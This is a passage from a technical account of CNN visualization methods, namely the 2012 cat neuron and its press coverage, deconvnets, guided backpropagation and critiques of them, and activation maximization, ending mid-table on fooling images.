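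A unit can produce a recognizable picture and still be a poor detector. The input that best matches a linear filter is the filter's own template, so if the best filter for faces was a patch with a face in it, its optimized image would be a clear face. Yet that filter would classify only 74 percent of the images correctly. A single image also leaves out whatever else excites the unit, as Erhan's group had conceded. Le and colleagues do not report how the cat unit responds to dogs or foxes, for example, and a blurred picture with pointed ears and two eyes does not show whether the unit responds to them too.

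The picture also does not show that the network uses the unit to represent cats. The network was trained to reconstruct its input and had no output for "cat". The group later trained a network with labels, starting from one that had learned from YouTube and ImageNet images without them. They added classifiers for about 22,000 ImageNet categories and adjusted all the weights. This network reached 15.8 percent accuracy, compared with 13.6 percent for the same network trained from random weights and 9.3 percent for the best earlier result. Learning without labels therefore helped, but it accounted for less than half of the improvement over the earlier result. The experiment does not show whether a cat unit contributed, because the group did not switch one off to see what would change.

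Later researchers ran this kind of test on networks trained with labels. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), Morcos and colleagues found in 2018 that units with a strong preference for one class were no more important to overall accuracy than other units, and perhaps less so. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) reports that removing a single unit can still greatly reduce accuracy on particular classes. The drop was more than 10 percent for some, such as "bedroom" and "youth hostel", where detecting beds is important. A network might also use a unit whose removal does no harm, because other units may do the same job, as *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) points out. Selectivity therefore doesn't show whether a network uses a unit, and the 2012 experiments tested only selectivity.

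### The cat in the news

Google announced the work on 26 June 2012, as the International Conference on Machine Learning opened in Edinburgh. Dean and Ng (2012) wrote in *Using large-scale brain simulations for machine learning and A.I* that one artificial neuron had "learned to respond strongly to pictures of... cats". They compared the network to a newborn brain that watches YouTube for a week, but the research paper describes three days of training on still frames.

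Most of the coverage presented a finding about one unit as a finding about the whole network. BBC's *Google computer works out how to spot cats* reported that after three days "the network could spot a cat", but gave no accuracy figure. Owano (2012), in *Google team*, wrote that the network had taught itself to identify cats. Jeff Dean had told the New York Times that the system "basically invented the concept of a cat", and Moe (2012), in *Google's artificial brain keeps watching cat videos*, repeated the idea without attributing it to him. The paper's language was not much more cautious. Le and colleagues wrote that the network had learned the "concepts" of cat faces and human bodies, and that the units "function as detectors".

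Press reports also mishandled the figures. Clark's Wired UK report, *Google's Artificial Brain Learns to Find Cat Videos*, gave all three accuracies but left out the 64.8 percent baseline for always answering "no". Clark also wrote that the network began to recognize cats after receiving a list of 20,000 items, confusing the search for the cat unit with the later ImageNet experiment. The Week's *Did Google just give birth to artificial intelligence?* credited the machine with picking out cats "with 70 percent more accuracy than previous efforts". The 70 percent is the relative improvement from 9.3 to 15.8 percent across all 22,000 categories. On cats, the best unit scored 74.8 percent, compared with 68.5 percent for K-means.

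Few reports mentioned that the researchers had needed labelled pictures to find the unit. Ng explained this in an NPR interview, *A Massive Google Network Learns To Identify — Cats* (2012). He said the group had guessed that cats would be common on YouTube, then showed the network pictures with and without cats to see whether any neuron responded only to the cats. He added that "the point wasn't to find a cat". He also said that the neuron "consistently responds to pictures of cats", which is generous because it misclassified a quarter of the test images.

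The researchers computed each optimized image by running a search on a single unit, which they had already picked out for its response to labelled cats or faces. Some press coverage also misdescribed this process. Smithsonian magazine wrote that the network "was able to create its own digital image of a cat's face", and HEXUS wrote that the computer had distilled many images of faces into one.

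## How does a deconvolutional network picture a unit?

A deconvolutional network, or deconvnet, shows what a unit responded to in a particular photograph. It runs a convolutional network's operations in reverse, from one activation down to the pixels. Le and colleagues could show the photographs that activated their cat unit most, or an image synthesized to activate it, but neither kind of picture marks what the unit responded to within a photograph. Zeiler and Fergus's group originally developed deconvnets to learn features from images without labels, and the two first used one to picture units in 2013.

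### From learning method to probe

In 2010, Zeiler, Krishnan and colleagues introduced the model in *Deconvolutional Networks*. A convolutional network computes its channels from the image, whereas this model starts with the channels and builds the image. Each activation adds a copy of its channel's filter to the image, scaled by the activation, and the sum of these copies should match the original. For a greyscale image y, filters fₖ and channels zₖ, training minimizes

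(λ/2) ‖Σₖ zₖ ∗ fₖ − y‖² + Σₖ |zₖ|

where ∗ stands for convolution and |zₖ| is the sum of the absolute activations in channel k. As in the objective for the cat network, the first term measures the reconstruction error and the second favours low activity. Here it keeps most activations at zero, so the model has to describe the image with few filters. No formula gives the activations directly, and the group had to search for them anew for every image.

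They trained three-layer models on small photographs of fruit and vegetables or of city scenes. To see what the upper layers had learned, they projected the filters down to pixels, which took no special technique because the model already computed pixels from activations. The first layer contained edges, the second corners, T-junctions and curves, and the third boxes and groups of parallel lines.

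In 2010, Zeiler and Fergus saw little promise in ordinary convolutional networks for difficult images. In *Learning Image Decompositions with Hierarchical Sparse Coding*, they objected that gradients vanish in very deep networks and that training requires an inconveniently large amount of labelled data.

The 2010 model had no pooling. *Adaptive Deconvolutional Networks for Mid and High Level Feature Learning* (Zeiler, Taylor and Fergus, 2011) added max pooling. Pooling discards the position of each maximum, which the model needs in order to put the values back, so the group recorded these positions for every image and called the records switches.

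With the switches, a single fourth-layer activation produced a picture of part of a photograph. For a photograph of a woman, the second-strongest activation produced her left eye, mouth and left shoulder but little else, and the third-strongest produced mainly her hair. To test what the switches contributed, Zeiler and colleagues reconstructed images without them. Placing each value at the centre of its neighbourhood made the shapes jitter, and spreading it evenly blurred them. The sharpness of the pictures thus depends on positions taken from the photograph. Later critics of the method discussed this dependence.

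In his doctoral thesis, *Hierarchical Convolutional Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, Zeiler (2014) explains why he moved from deconvolutional networks to networks trained with labels. Deconvolutional networks had difficulty matching the best classifiers. Adding a classification term to their training made them unstable, and searching for the activations of millions of images would have taken too much time and memory. AlexNet appeared around the same time. The change was simple, he writes, because the forward pass of one kind of network is the backward pass of the other. His group could attach a deconvolutional network to a trained convolutional network and use it only for visualization.

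### The backward pass

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, describe the procedure. It begins with an ordinary forward pass, in which a photograph goes up through the trained network and each pooling layer records its switches. The deconvnet then works downwards:

1. Keep the activation of interest and set all the others in its layer to zero.
2. Unpool, by putting each value back where its switch points and filling the rest of the neighbourhood with zeros.
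3. Rectify, by replacing negative values with zero.
4. Filter, using transposed versions of the network's own filters, to obtain values for the layer below.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the values are pixels, leaving out the unpooling where a layer has no pooling.

Suppose a pooling layer receives a block of four activations, with 1 and 5 in the upper row and 2 and 3 in the lower. It passes on the 5, and the switch records "upper right". On the way down, unpooling returns the 5 to the upper right and replaces the other three values with zeros. Further down the network, the value that arrives from above usually differs from the original maximum. If 0.8 arrives, unpooling puts 0.8 in the upper right.

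Transposed filtering uses each weight in the opposite direction. The deconvnet multiplies a unit's value by each of its weights and sends the products to the corresponding places in the unit's patch in the layer below. Where patches overlap, it adds the products. In practice, it does this by flipping each filter vertically and horizontally and convolving as usual.

The row of seven pixels from the beginning of this account, 0 0 0 1 1 1 1, shows how the steps fit together. The filter (−1, +1) turned it into 0 0 1 0 0 0, and pooling in pairs turned that into 0 1 0. The switch for the middle pair points to its first position. Unpooling gives 0 0 1 0 0 0, which rectification leaves unchanged, and transposed filtering puts a copy of the filter at the third and fourth pixels. The picture is 0 0 −1 1 0 0 0, a dark pixel next to a bright one where the edge is. If the edge moves one pixel to the right,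 the pooled row is still 0 1 0, but the switch now points to the second position, and the picture becomes 0 0 0 −1 1 0 0. The switch restores the position that pooling discarded. The rest of the bright area is missing from both pictures because the unit responded only to the edge.

In higher layers, a unit may have negative weights for some channels in the layer below. Transposed filtering then gives those channels negative values. Rectification sets these values to zero, so the picture leaves out features that would have lowered the unit's activation. Zeiler and Fergus reasoned that because activations in the network are never negative, valid reconstructions of them shouldn't be either. The deconvnet doesn't rectify after the last filtering step, so the finished picture can have dark as well as bright parts.

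In the 2014 conference version of the paper, Zeiler and Fergus report that they also tried removing values wherever the network's own rectification had blocked the signal during the forward pass, but the pictures were "significantly less clear". Their decision not to use this approach separates the deconvnet from an ordinary gradient, as does leaving out the steps that even out contrast between channels. They also acknowledge that the method pictures one activation at a time and not the joint activity of a layer.

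### Nine projections for each channel

One projection shows what excited a channel in one photograph. Zeiler and Fergus wanted to show the range of things that excite it, which they considered the main thing missing from earlier work. Activation maximization does not show this range, as Erhan's group had conceded, and Zeiler and Fergus objected that it also needs a carefully chosen starting image. They doubted that the Stanford group's analysis around the optimal stimulus would work for higher layers, where the changes a unit tolerates are too complex for a quadratic approximation.

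They therefore ran the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs through their network, found the nine strongest activations of a channel, and projected each one separately. They printed the nine projections beside the image patches the unit had responded to, to show which parts of each patch contributed to the activation.

For one channel in the fifth layer, the projections show grass in the background of the nine patches. The patches seem to have little else in common, and a viewer without the projections might look for a link between the objects in the foreground.

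The paper's main figure shows a random subset of channels, so the pictures were not chosen for their clarity. The projections show corners and combinations of edges and colours in the second layer, and textures, such as mesh patterns and printed text, in the third. Some fourth-layer channels respond to dog faces or birds' legs, and fifth-layer channels respond to whole objects, such as keyboards and dogs, in varied poses. The projections also exaggerate certain parts, such as dogs' eyes and noses.

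Nine examples are a very small sample, however. A fifth-layer channel has 13 by 13 activations for each photograph, or about 8.5 million for the whole validation set, so the nine strongest are roughly one in a million. Zeiler warned in his thesis that the strongest activations are only exemplars. For an earlier model of handwritten digits, he instead drew 16 activations at random from each channel's distribution and called the result a less biased view. The ImageNet pictures include no such random sample.

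The group also used projections to follow training. They pictured the strongest activation of randomly chosen channels at eight stages, from the first pass through the training set to the 64th. The lower layers settled within a few passes, but the upper ones took 40 to 50. Some pictures changed abruptly between stages because a different photograph now activated the channel most strongly, so a jump need not mean that the channel itself changed abruptly.

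### Do the upper layers match parts between images?

The variety within each group of nine suggests that upper layers are less sensitive to changes in the image than lower layers. Zeiler and Fergus measured this by shifting, scaling and rotating five photographs and comparing the activations before and after. Small changes had a large effect on the first layer and a much smaller one on the seventh. The network's output was stable when they shifted or scaled the photographs, but generally not when they rotated them.

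They then asked whether the network relates the same part of an object in different images, such as the left eyes of two dogs, even though nothing in its design makes it do so. They took five photographs of dogs facing the camera and covered the left eye in each, then the right eye, the nose, and random parts of the dog. If x is a layer's activations for the original photograph and x̃ its activations for the covered one, the change is ε = x − x̃. For each pair of dogs, they compared only the signs of the changes and counted the positions where they differed. Suppose covering the left eye lowers the first of three activations for both dogs, lowers the second for one dog but raises it for the other, and leaves the third unchanged for both. The signs then differ at one position out of three, a score of 0.33. A lower score means covering the part has a more consistent effect across dogs.

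| Covered part | Layer 5 | Layer 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Right eye | 0.067 ± 0.007 | 0.069 ± 0.015 |
| Left eye | 0.069 ± 0.007 | 0.068 ± 0.013 |
| Nose | 0.079 ± 0.017 | 0.069 ± 0.011 |
| Random part | 0.107 ± 0.017 | 0.073 ± 0.014 |

In layer 5, the effect was more consistent for eyes and noses than for random parts, and Zeiler and Fergus concluded that the network establishes some correspondence between parts. In layer 7, the difference nearly disappeared. They suggested that the upper layers may be distinguishing between breeds.

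The evidence is thin because five photographs give only ten pairs, and the ranges for the nose overlap with those for random parts. A simpler explanation is also possible. Fifth-layer activations still form a grid that follows the layout of the photograph, and dogs that face the camera have their eyes in similar places. Covering the eyes would then change similar cells of the grid for every dog, whether or not the network relates one eye to another. Random masks in different places on different dogs would change different cells. Layer 7 has no grid, so this would also account for the result there. A fairer comparison would cover the same arbitrary spot in all five photographs, but the paper does not say whether the random masks were placed that way. The 2014 version omits the test.

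### How the pictures changed AlexNet

Zeiler and Fergus used the pictures to examine a copy of AlexNet. Its first-layer filters mixed very fine and very coarse patterns, with little in between. The second-layer projections contained aliasing, a false pattern that arises when samples are too far apart.

AlexNet's first-layer filters move across the photograph in steps, or strides, of four pixels. Suppose it has stripes that repeat every five pixels. A filter that samples them at pixels 0, 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 takes each sample one pixel earlier in the cycle than the last, so its outputs repeat only every 20 pixels. The second layer then receives the same kind of signal as from much broader stripes. A stride of two gives two and a half samples per cycle, which is enough to distinguish the narrow stripes from the broad ones.

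Shrinking the first-layer filters from 11 by 11 pixels to 7 by 7 and reducing the stride from four to two made the filters more distinct, left fewer of them "dead", and removed the false patterns in the second layer. The error rate also fell. The table gives top-5 errors in percent.

| Networks | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, one network, as replicated by Zeiler and Fergus | 18.1 | – |
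| Redesign, one network | 16.5 | – |
| Redesign with more channels in layers 3 to 5, one network | 16.0 | 16.1 |
| AlexNet, five networks, as originally published | 16.4 | 16.4 |
| Redesign, five networks | 15.3 | 15.3 |
| Five redesigned networks and the one with more channels | 14.7 | 14.8 |

The fairest comparison is between the single networks, 18.1 and 16.5 percent, because the same researchers trained both. The difference is about 800 of the 50,000 validation photographs. It is unlikely to be due to chance, since the replication came within 0.1 points of the published AlexNet result, which suggests that separate training runs differ little.

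The pictures can account for at most the 1.6 points, and possibly for much less, because Zeiler and Fergus also made other changes. AlexNet's designers had split it between two graphics processors and left out some connections between the halves. Zeiler and Fergus used one processor and restored those connections in layers 3 to 5, a change unrelated to the pictures. They also gave the second layer a stride of two, which offset the first layer's finer sampling and kept the grid at 13 by 13 by the third layer. The paper reports no network with only the smaller filters, only the shorter stride or only the restored connections.

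Some of the design changes prompted by pictures did not depend on the deconvnet. First-layer filters can be printed directly, and that was enough to reveal the missing middle frequencies. Printed filters also showed that a few first-layer filters grew to dominate the rest during training, so Zeiler and Fergus scaled down any convolutional filter whose typical weight exceeded 0.1, a step they called crucial. Only the aliasing in the second layer required projections to detect. It suggested a shorter stride, and this is the strongest case for the deconvnet as a design tool.

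The pictures contributed even less to the ensemble's error rate of 14.8 percent. Five redesigned networks reached 15.3 percent, compared with 16.4 percent for five AlexNets. Adding a network with more channels lowered the rate to 14.8 percent, and nothing in the pictures had prompted that change. In 2013 Zeiler and Fergus called this the best published result. Their 2014 version lists two better ones. Andrew Howard reached 13.5 percent by relying on altered copies of the training photographs, and Clarifai, Zeiler's own winning entry in the 2013 contest, reached 11.7 percent.

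### Covering parts of the photograph

The redesign shows that the pictures could be useful, but a useful picture might still misrepresent what excites a particular unit. To check, the two researchers slid a grey square across a photograph. At each position, they measured the total activity of the fifth-layer channel that had responded most strongly to the uncovered photograph, and the probability that the network gave to the correct class.

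The first of three examples is an image of a Pomeranian with a tennis ball. The projection for the strongest channel showed the dog's face. When the square covered the face, the channel's activity fell and the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply. If the ball was still visible, the network's top prediction became "tennis ball".

In the other two examples, the channel and the classifier depended on different parts of the image. The strongest channel for a photograph of a car responded to text on the bodywork, but covering the wheel lowered the probability of the correct label, "car wheel", the most. In a photograph of an Afghan hound with people, the strongest channel responded to the faces, while the classification depended on the dog. A projection can therefore explain a channel's response correctly but reveal little about the network's decision, which draws on many channels.

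In each case, the channel's activity dropped strongly when the square covered the region that appeared in the projection. Zeiler and Fergus concluded that the projection "genuinely corresponds to the image structure that stimulates that feature map", and that this validated their other pictures too. The test provides some evidence because the square visited every part of the photograph, so it could have revealed a projection that pointed to the wrong place.

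Still, three channels from one layer are little evidence for trusting pictures of hundreds of channels in four layers. The square is also too coarse to check whether the projections reveal which structures within a patch excite the unit, which is why Zeiler and Fergus say they are more than crops of the photograph. A plain crop of the Pomeranian's face would have passed the occlusion test just as well. The test confirms where the channel was responding, but not whether the eyes and nose that stand out in such pictures matter more to it than the fur around them. Zeiler and Fergus could have run a more demanding test on the grass channel by covering first the grass and then the foreground objects in each of the nine patches, but the paper reports no such experiment.

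## Does a deconvolution picture show the unit or the input image?

A projection from a high layer looks like a fragment of a photograph. Zeiler and Fergus expected this, because the switches come from a particular image. They wrote that the result "resembles a small piece of the original input image", with each structure weighted by its contribution to the activation. This weighting would make the projection a picture of the unit. Between 2014 and 2018, several groups found that, in a network's upper layers, the weighting depends surprisingly little on which unit is projected, and that most of the sharp detail comes from the photograph.

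### The difference is at the rectifier

In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, published a month after the deconvnet paper, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman compared the deconvnet with an ordinary gradient. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients, also starts at a chosen unit and works down to the pixels. At a convolutional layer, it convolves the signal from above with the flipped filter, as the deconvnet does. At a max pooling layer, a small change to an input affects the output only if that input is the maximum, so the gradient goes to the position recorded by the deconvnet's switch.

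Backpropagation and the deconvnet differ at the rectifier. Let X be the rectifier's input during the forward pass and R the signal that reaches it from above during the backward pass. Backpropagation keeps R where X is positive, while the deconvnet keeps R where R itself is positive. Guided backpropagation, which came a year later, requires both to be positive.

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
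| Forward input X | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| Backward signal R | −1 | 2 | 4 |
| Gradient | −1 | 0 | 4 |
| Deconvnet | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Unit 1 is active in this photograph, but it lowers the activation of the chosen unit. The gradient keeps this negative influence, while the other two methods drop it. Unit 2 is inactive, but the deconvnet still passes a signal down through it. The deconvnet can therefore draw a feature that did not contribute to the chosen unit's activation.

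Only the gradient has an exact meaning, as the rate at which the activation changes with each pixel. Simonyan and his co-authors displayed the gradient's size at each pixel as a "saliency map" of the photograph. They regarded gradient methods as a generalization of the deconvnet, because one can compute a gradient for a unit in any layer, including the final layer of class scores.

### Guided backpropagation

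In *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced guided backpropagation while studying networks without pooling. They replaced each pooling layer with a convolution that moves in steps of two pixels. On ImageNet, their network's top prediction was wrong for 41.2 percent of the validation photographs, compared with 40.7 percent for AlexNet, which has about six times as many weights.

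A network without pooling has no switches, so the Freiburg group could run a deconvnet on it without an input image. This produced clear patterns in the first three layers, with Gabor filters appearing only in the third, but no sharp or recognizable structure in higher layers. The group reasoned that lower units tolerate little variation, so one pattern can represent them, while no single image represents a higher unit. They concluded that getting a reasonable picture of a higher unit requires an input image.

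Guided backpropagation gets information about the image from the rectifiers, using the record of which units were active in the forward pass in place of the switches. To compare the methods, Springenberg and colleagues added max pooling to their trained network, which gave them switches to use or leave out. Guided backpropagation worked equally well with or without the switches, but the deconvnet "fails completely" without them. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the deconvnet because the network had been trained without pooling. But guided backpropagation also gave cleaner pictures than the deconvnet on a close copy of AlexNet that had been trained with pooling.

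The group judged all these pictures by eye, and others treated their sharpness as a merit. Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues (2016), in *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks*, wrote that guided backpropagation gave the sharpest pictures of the features important for classification. A survey, *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), still credits it with "higher interpretability quality". But if the method works only with information from a photograph, a sharp picture may show more about the photograph than about the unit.

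### The same picture for different units

Mahendran and Vedaldi tested this in *Salient deconvolutional networks* (2016) by changing the unit while keeping the same photograph. A backward pass takes as inputs the choice of unit and what the forward pass recorded, namely the switches and the masks that mark which rectifiers let a signal through. In Zeiler and Fergus's procedure, both inputs change from one channel to the next, because each channel gets the photographs that excite it most. Their pictures would therefore differ between channels even if the choice of unit had no effect on the backward pass.

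Mahendran and Vedaldi ran a photograph of a house through AlexNet and kept the information recorded on that pass fixed. They then projected the most active unit, another unit chosen at random, and a random positive mixture of all the units in the layer. They did this for the last pooling layer and for the class scores, using the deconvnet, the gradient and their own version of guided backpropagation. The pictures barely differed, especially those from the class scores. They concluded that such pictures are poor direct characterizations of units, particularly deep ones. They judged the similarity by eye and did not measure it.

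To find out where the sharpness comes from, they built eight backward passes by combining four treatments of the rectifier (the forward mask, backward rectification, both or neither) with two ways of undoing pooling (using the switches, or placing every value at the centre of its neighbourhood). Image edges appeared only with backward rectification. The forward masks made the pictures considerably sharper, and the switches made them a little sharper still.

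Backward rectification fixes the contrast of the picture by removing negative signals. A negative signal would add a copy of a filter with light and dark swapped, which would partly cancel the normal copies. When all signals are positive, each copy has the same contrast as the edge that activated its filter. Mahendran and Vedaldi compared this to a known property of the Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves. The outlines in an image remain recognizable if the strength of every wave is randomized but its position is kept. The switches and masks likewise record where features are, but not their strength.

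The switches nevertheless contain a lot of information about the photograph. Mahendran and Vedaldi trained networks to reconstruct images from a network's output together with the switches, the masks, or both. The reconstruction error was 36 percent lower with the switches than with the masks, and 46 percent lower with both than with the masks alone. The switches are therefore more useful to a network trained to recover the image, even though the masks do more to sharpen a projection.

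Activation maximization largely avoids this problem. It usually starts from noise and recomputes the switches and masks at every step, so they don't carry details from a chosen photograph into the optimized image. It can still mislead in other ways.

### How random filters can redraw a photograph

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, explained why the choice of unit matters so little. They began with an untrained network that has one convolutional layer with random filters, a rectifier, and output units with random weights. A faithful picture of one of these output units should look like noise, but they proved that, under certain assumptions, guided backpropagation returns approximately the input image.

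In a small example, the input patch has two pixels, (0, 1), and there are four filters, (1, 2), (−1, 2), (1, −2) and (−1, −2). Only the first two respond to the patch. Each filter occurs twice, once connected to the output unit with weight +1 and once with weight −1. Guided backpropagation adds the active filters that have a positive output weight, (1, 2) + (−1, 2) = (0, 4), which is the patch at four times the strength. The gradient adds each active filter once and subtracts it once, which gives (0, 0). The deconvnet without pooling adds all four filters with positive weights, whether or not they are active, and also gives (0, 0).

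With random filters the cancellation is not exact, and the gradient and the deconvnet produce noise. The general result for guided backpropagation rests on an average. If the entries of a filter w are independent Gaussian numbers with mean zero and standard deviation c, then for a patch y

E[w · 1(w·y > 0)] = (c/√(2π)) · y/‖y‖

where E denotes the average over filters and 1(w·y > 0) is one for active filters and zero for the rest. The active filters all point partly in the direction of y. In every other direction, they point one way as often as the other, so those parts cancel. Adding up the overlapping patches gives the image.

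Max pooling makes the deconvnet behave nearly the same as guided backpropagation. A pooling layer picks the position where a filter responds most strongly, and the filter is almost always active there. The switches therefore restrict the deconvnet to active filters, much as the forward mask does in guided backpropagation. Nie and his co-authors suggest that the imperfect match between the two may explain the odd texture in deconvnet pictures.

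The proof assumes that there are many filters and that all patches have equal norm. Without equal norms, faint patches would come out as strongly as bright ones. The number of filters needed depends on their size. For filters of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, about a thousand are enough to bring the estimation error below 0.1. A network whose units each receive the whole image would need far more. In the group's experiments, a random fully connected network with 70,000 hidden units gave a worse picture than a random convolutional network with 64 filters.

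The experiments on untrained networks matched the theory. With a photograph of a tabby cat and a three-layer convolutional network with random weights, only guided backpropagation produced a recognizable cat. With max pooling added, the deconvnet did too. In VGG-16, a 16-layer ImageNet network, both methods reproduced the cat in fine detail when all the weights were random.

The argument is less rigorous for trained filters, which are not random. Many first-layer filters detect edges, so patches without edges drop out, and later convolutional layers remove more patches. Nie and colleagues therefore call the result partial image recovery. To explain why the remaining picture is the same for every class, they point out that two units in the first fully connected layer of VGG-16 have weights with nearly the same distribution. But two units with the same distribution of weights can still have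 their large weights on quite different inputs, so for trained networks the experiments are better evidence than this argument.

In one experiment, they took 10,000 ImageNet photographs, picked two class scores at random for each, and measured the distance between the two pictures each method produced. In both trained and untrained versions of VGG-16, the average distance was much larger for the gradient than for the deconvnet or guided backpropagation. The small distances for the deconvnet and guided backpropagation are strong evidence that the choice of class hardly affects their pictures. The large distance for the gradient is harder to interpret, since two pictures full of unrelated noise are also far apart. A noisy gradient can change at every pixel and still be strongest over the same object, which may be why Mahendran and Vedaldi, comparing the pictures by eye, found that gradients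 hardly changed either.

The group also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that VGG-16 classified it as a "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient picture changed considerably, while the other two stayed almost the same. In another test, they kept the trained convolutional layers and gave the fully connected layers random weights. Guided backpropagation produced almost the same picture as before, although the network could no longer classify anything. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, likewise replaced the later layers' weights with random ones and found that deconvnet and guided backpropagation pictures do not depend on those layers.

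### A filter differs from what it detects

In *Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017), Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues raised a separate objection that applies even to a single linear unit. Their co-author Dumitru Erhan had led the Montreal work on activation maximization. In their example, each input is the sum of a signal and a distractor. The signal is y · (1, 0), where y is the number the unit should output. The distractor is ε · (1, 1), where ε is random and unrelated to y. The weights (1, −1) give the correct output because they cancel the distractor.

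For example, if y = 0.5 and ε = 2, the input is (2.5, 2) and the output is 2.5 − 2 = 0.5. The signal in this input is (0.5, 0), so only the first pixel carries it. A linear unit has no rectifiers, so the deconvnet, guided backpropagation and the gradient all return the weights, (1, −1). The picture shows the second pixel as prominently as the first, though the second contains only the distractor. If the distractor changed to ε · (1, 2), the right weights would be (1, −0.5), and the picture would change even though the signal had not.

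For a linear unit, deconvolution returns the unit's weights. The weights correctly describe what the unit computes, so this is a fault only if the picture is meant to show the input pattern that caused an activation, as Zeiler and Fergus intended. Activation maximization has the same limitation, since it also returns a linear unit's weights.

Kindermans and colleagues checked whether the problem occurs in VGG-16. For each unit, they estimated the signal by assuming that it lies along the direction of the weights, subtracted it from the unit's input, and measured how well a linear function of the remainder could predict the output. A good estimate would leave a remainder with no information about the output. In the first layer, subtracting the estimate removed some of this information, but in higher layers the weight directions did little better than random ones.

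Their alternative, PatternNet, replaces the weights in the backward pass with directions learned from data. In its simplest form, the direction is the covariance of the input with the output, divided by the variance of the output. In the example this gives (1, 0), the correct signal. On photographs, PatternNet produced crisp pictures close to the original image without backward rectification. After the work of Nie's group, closeness to the original is no longer clearly an advantage. Sixt and colleagues argued that PatternNet's backward pass also tends to end in the same direction wherever it starts, although they noted that this might be desirable if that direction is the signal.

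### What the pictures can still locate

Even if a projection's detail comes from the photograph, the projection might still show where the unit's stimulus was. The occlusion test supports this weaker claim, since covering the pictured region lowered the channel's activity. However, any backward pass from a convolutional unit must end in the patch of the image that feeds into that unit. Mahendran and Vedaldi found that the apparent focus of pictures from VGG-16's last pooling layer came mostly from this restriction, and that a backward pass with random weights was confined in a similar way.

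Class units receive the whole image, so only the picture can show where the object is. Mahendran and Vedaldi tested whether it does on 4,276 photographs with known outlines of the main object. They projected the most active class unit back to the image and gave the result to a program that separates an object from its background. As a baseline, they gave the program the same blurred spot for every photograph. They scored the program's region against the true one by dividing the area common to both by the area covered by either.

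| Picture given to the program (AlexNet) | Overlap, percent | Pixels labelled correctly, percent |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 57.1 | 82.8 |
| Guided backpropagation | 55.6 | 82.3 |
| Deconvnet | 48.3 | 75.9 |
| Blurred spot | 46.3 | 79.0 |

The deconvnet did slightly better than the spot on one measure and worse on the other. The gradient and guided backpropagation did locate objects in photographs, but they highlighted the main object whichever class unit the researchers chose, so they don't show which class the unit stands for.

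The pictures are better evidence about units in the lower layers. The Freiburg group obtained clear patterns there without using a photograph, so those patterns must come from the weights. Nie's group found that giving the first layer random weights blurred the guided backpropagation picture, while randomizing the fully connected layers hardly affected it. The false patterns that Zeiler and Fergus saw in AlexNet's second layer could therefore reflect a real property of the network, and the case for a shorter stride does not depend on the disputed pictures of higher layers.

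The fifth-layer grass channel in "Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks" is harder to assess. Its deconvnet pictures show the grass but not the objects in the foreground. If the deconvnet simply redrew each patch, those objects should have appeared too, so the channel may have had some influence on the pictures. One could check by projecting a different channel from the same position in the same nine photographs. If grass dominated those pictures too, the original pictures would be little evidence of what the original channel detects.

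## Why does unconstrained optimization give unrecognizable images?

Activation maximization takes no detail from a photograph, but in networks that classify photographs, it tends to produce images that people can't recognize. The Oxford group was, to its knowledge, the first to apply the method to an ImageNet classifier, and its pictures showed only parts of objects.

### The Oxford class images

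In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman looked for the image I that maximizes

S_c(I) − λ‖I‖²

where S_c is the score for class c and λ sets how heavily large pixel values count against the image. During training, the network had received each photograph with the average training image subtracted. The search therefore started from an image of zeros, which stood for that average, and the group added the average back at the end.

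The penalty limits the overall strength of the image, as the fixed norm does in the Montreal procedure. Each step follows ∂S_c/∂I − 2λI, so the pull towards zero grows with the pixel values. For a linear unit with weights w, the two terms balance at I = w/(2λ). With weights of (3, 4) and λ = 2.5, this gives (0.6, 0.8), the same image that a fixed norm of 1 produces. The penalty constrains nothing else about the image, so it does not favour any particular relation between neighbouring pixels.

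The group maximized the score because the probability also rises when the scores of other classes fall. They tried both, and the results for the probability were "not visually prominent". The gradient of the probability P_c shows the difference:

∂P_c/∂I = P_c (∂S_c/∂I − Σₖ Pₖ ∂Sₖ/∂I)

The sum pushes the image away from whatever excites other classes. The gradient is also multiplied by P_c, the target class's probability, which may help explain the poor results. If 1,000 classes start out equally likely, P_c is 0.001, so the search begins with a very small gradient. In *Feature Visualization* (2017), Olah and his co-authors likewise suggest that the softmax may simply be hard to optimize through. They also tried an equivalent objective that is usually easier to optimize, but it seemed no better, which is weak evidence against this explanation.

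The Oxford images contained some recognizable features, such as dog faces, fox ears and cup handles. Parts often appeared several times in one image. The fox image, for example, had ears scattered across it instead of a single fox. Yosinski and colleagues later called such images "slightly discernible". The Oxford paper does not report how confidently the network classified the images.

### Unrecognizable images with confident labels

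Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, searched for images that a network classifies with high confidence, meaning a high softmax probability for one class. They had hoped the images would be recognizable. They used two networks, a close copy of AlexNet and the smaller convolutional network LeNet, which misclassified 0.94 percent of the MNIST test digits.

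"Deep Neural Networks Are Easily Fooled" mainly used an evolutionary algorithm, which needs no gradient. The algorithm repeatedly picks an image, changes it at random and runs it through the network. If the new image gets a higher confidence for some class than any earlier image did, it becomes the best image for that class. The paper tested two image encodings. In the direct encoding, every pixel value changes independently. In the indirect encoding, a separate small network computes the colour of each pixel from its position, which favours symmetry and repetition. Visitors to the website PicBreeder had already shown that the indirect encoding can produce recognizable pictures, by selecting the images they liked and breeding new ones from them.

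The table gives the confidences for evolved images and for real photographs from the group's *Supplementary Material for Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2015).

| Images | Generations | Median confidence, percent |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, direct encoding | 200 | 99.99 |
| MNIST, indirect encoding | 200 | 99.99 |
| ImageNet, direct encoding | 20,000 | 21.59 |
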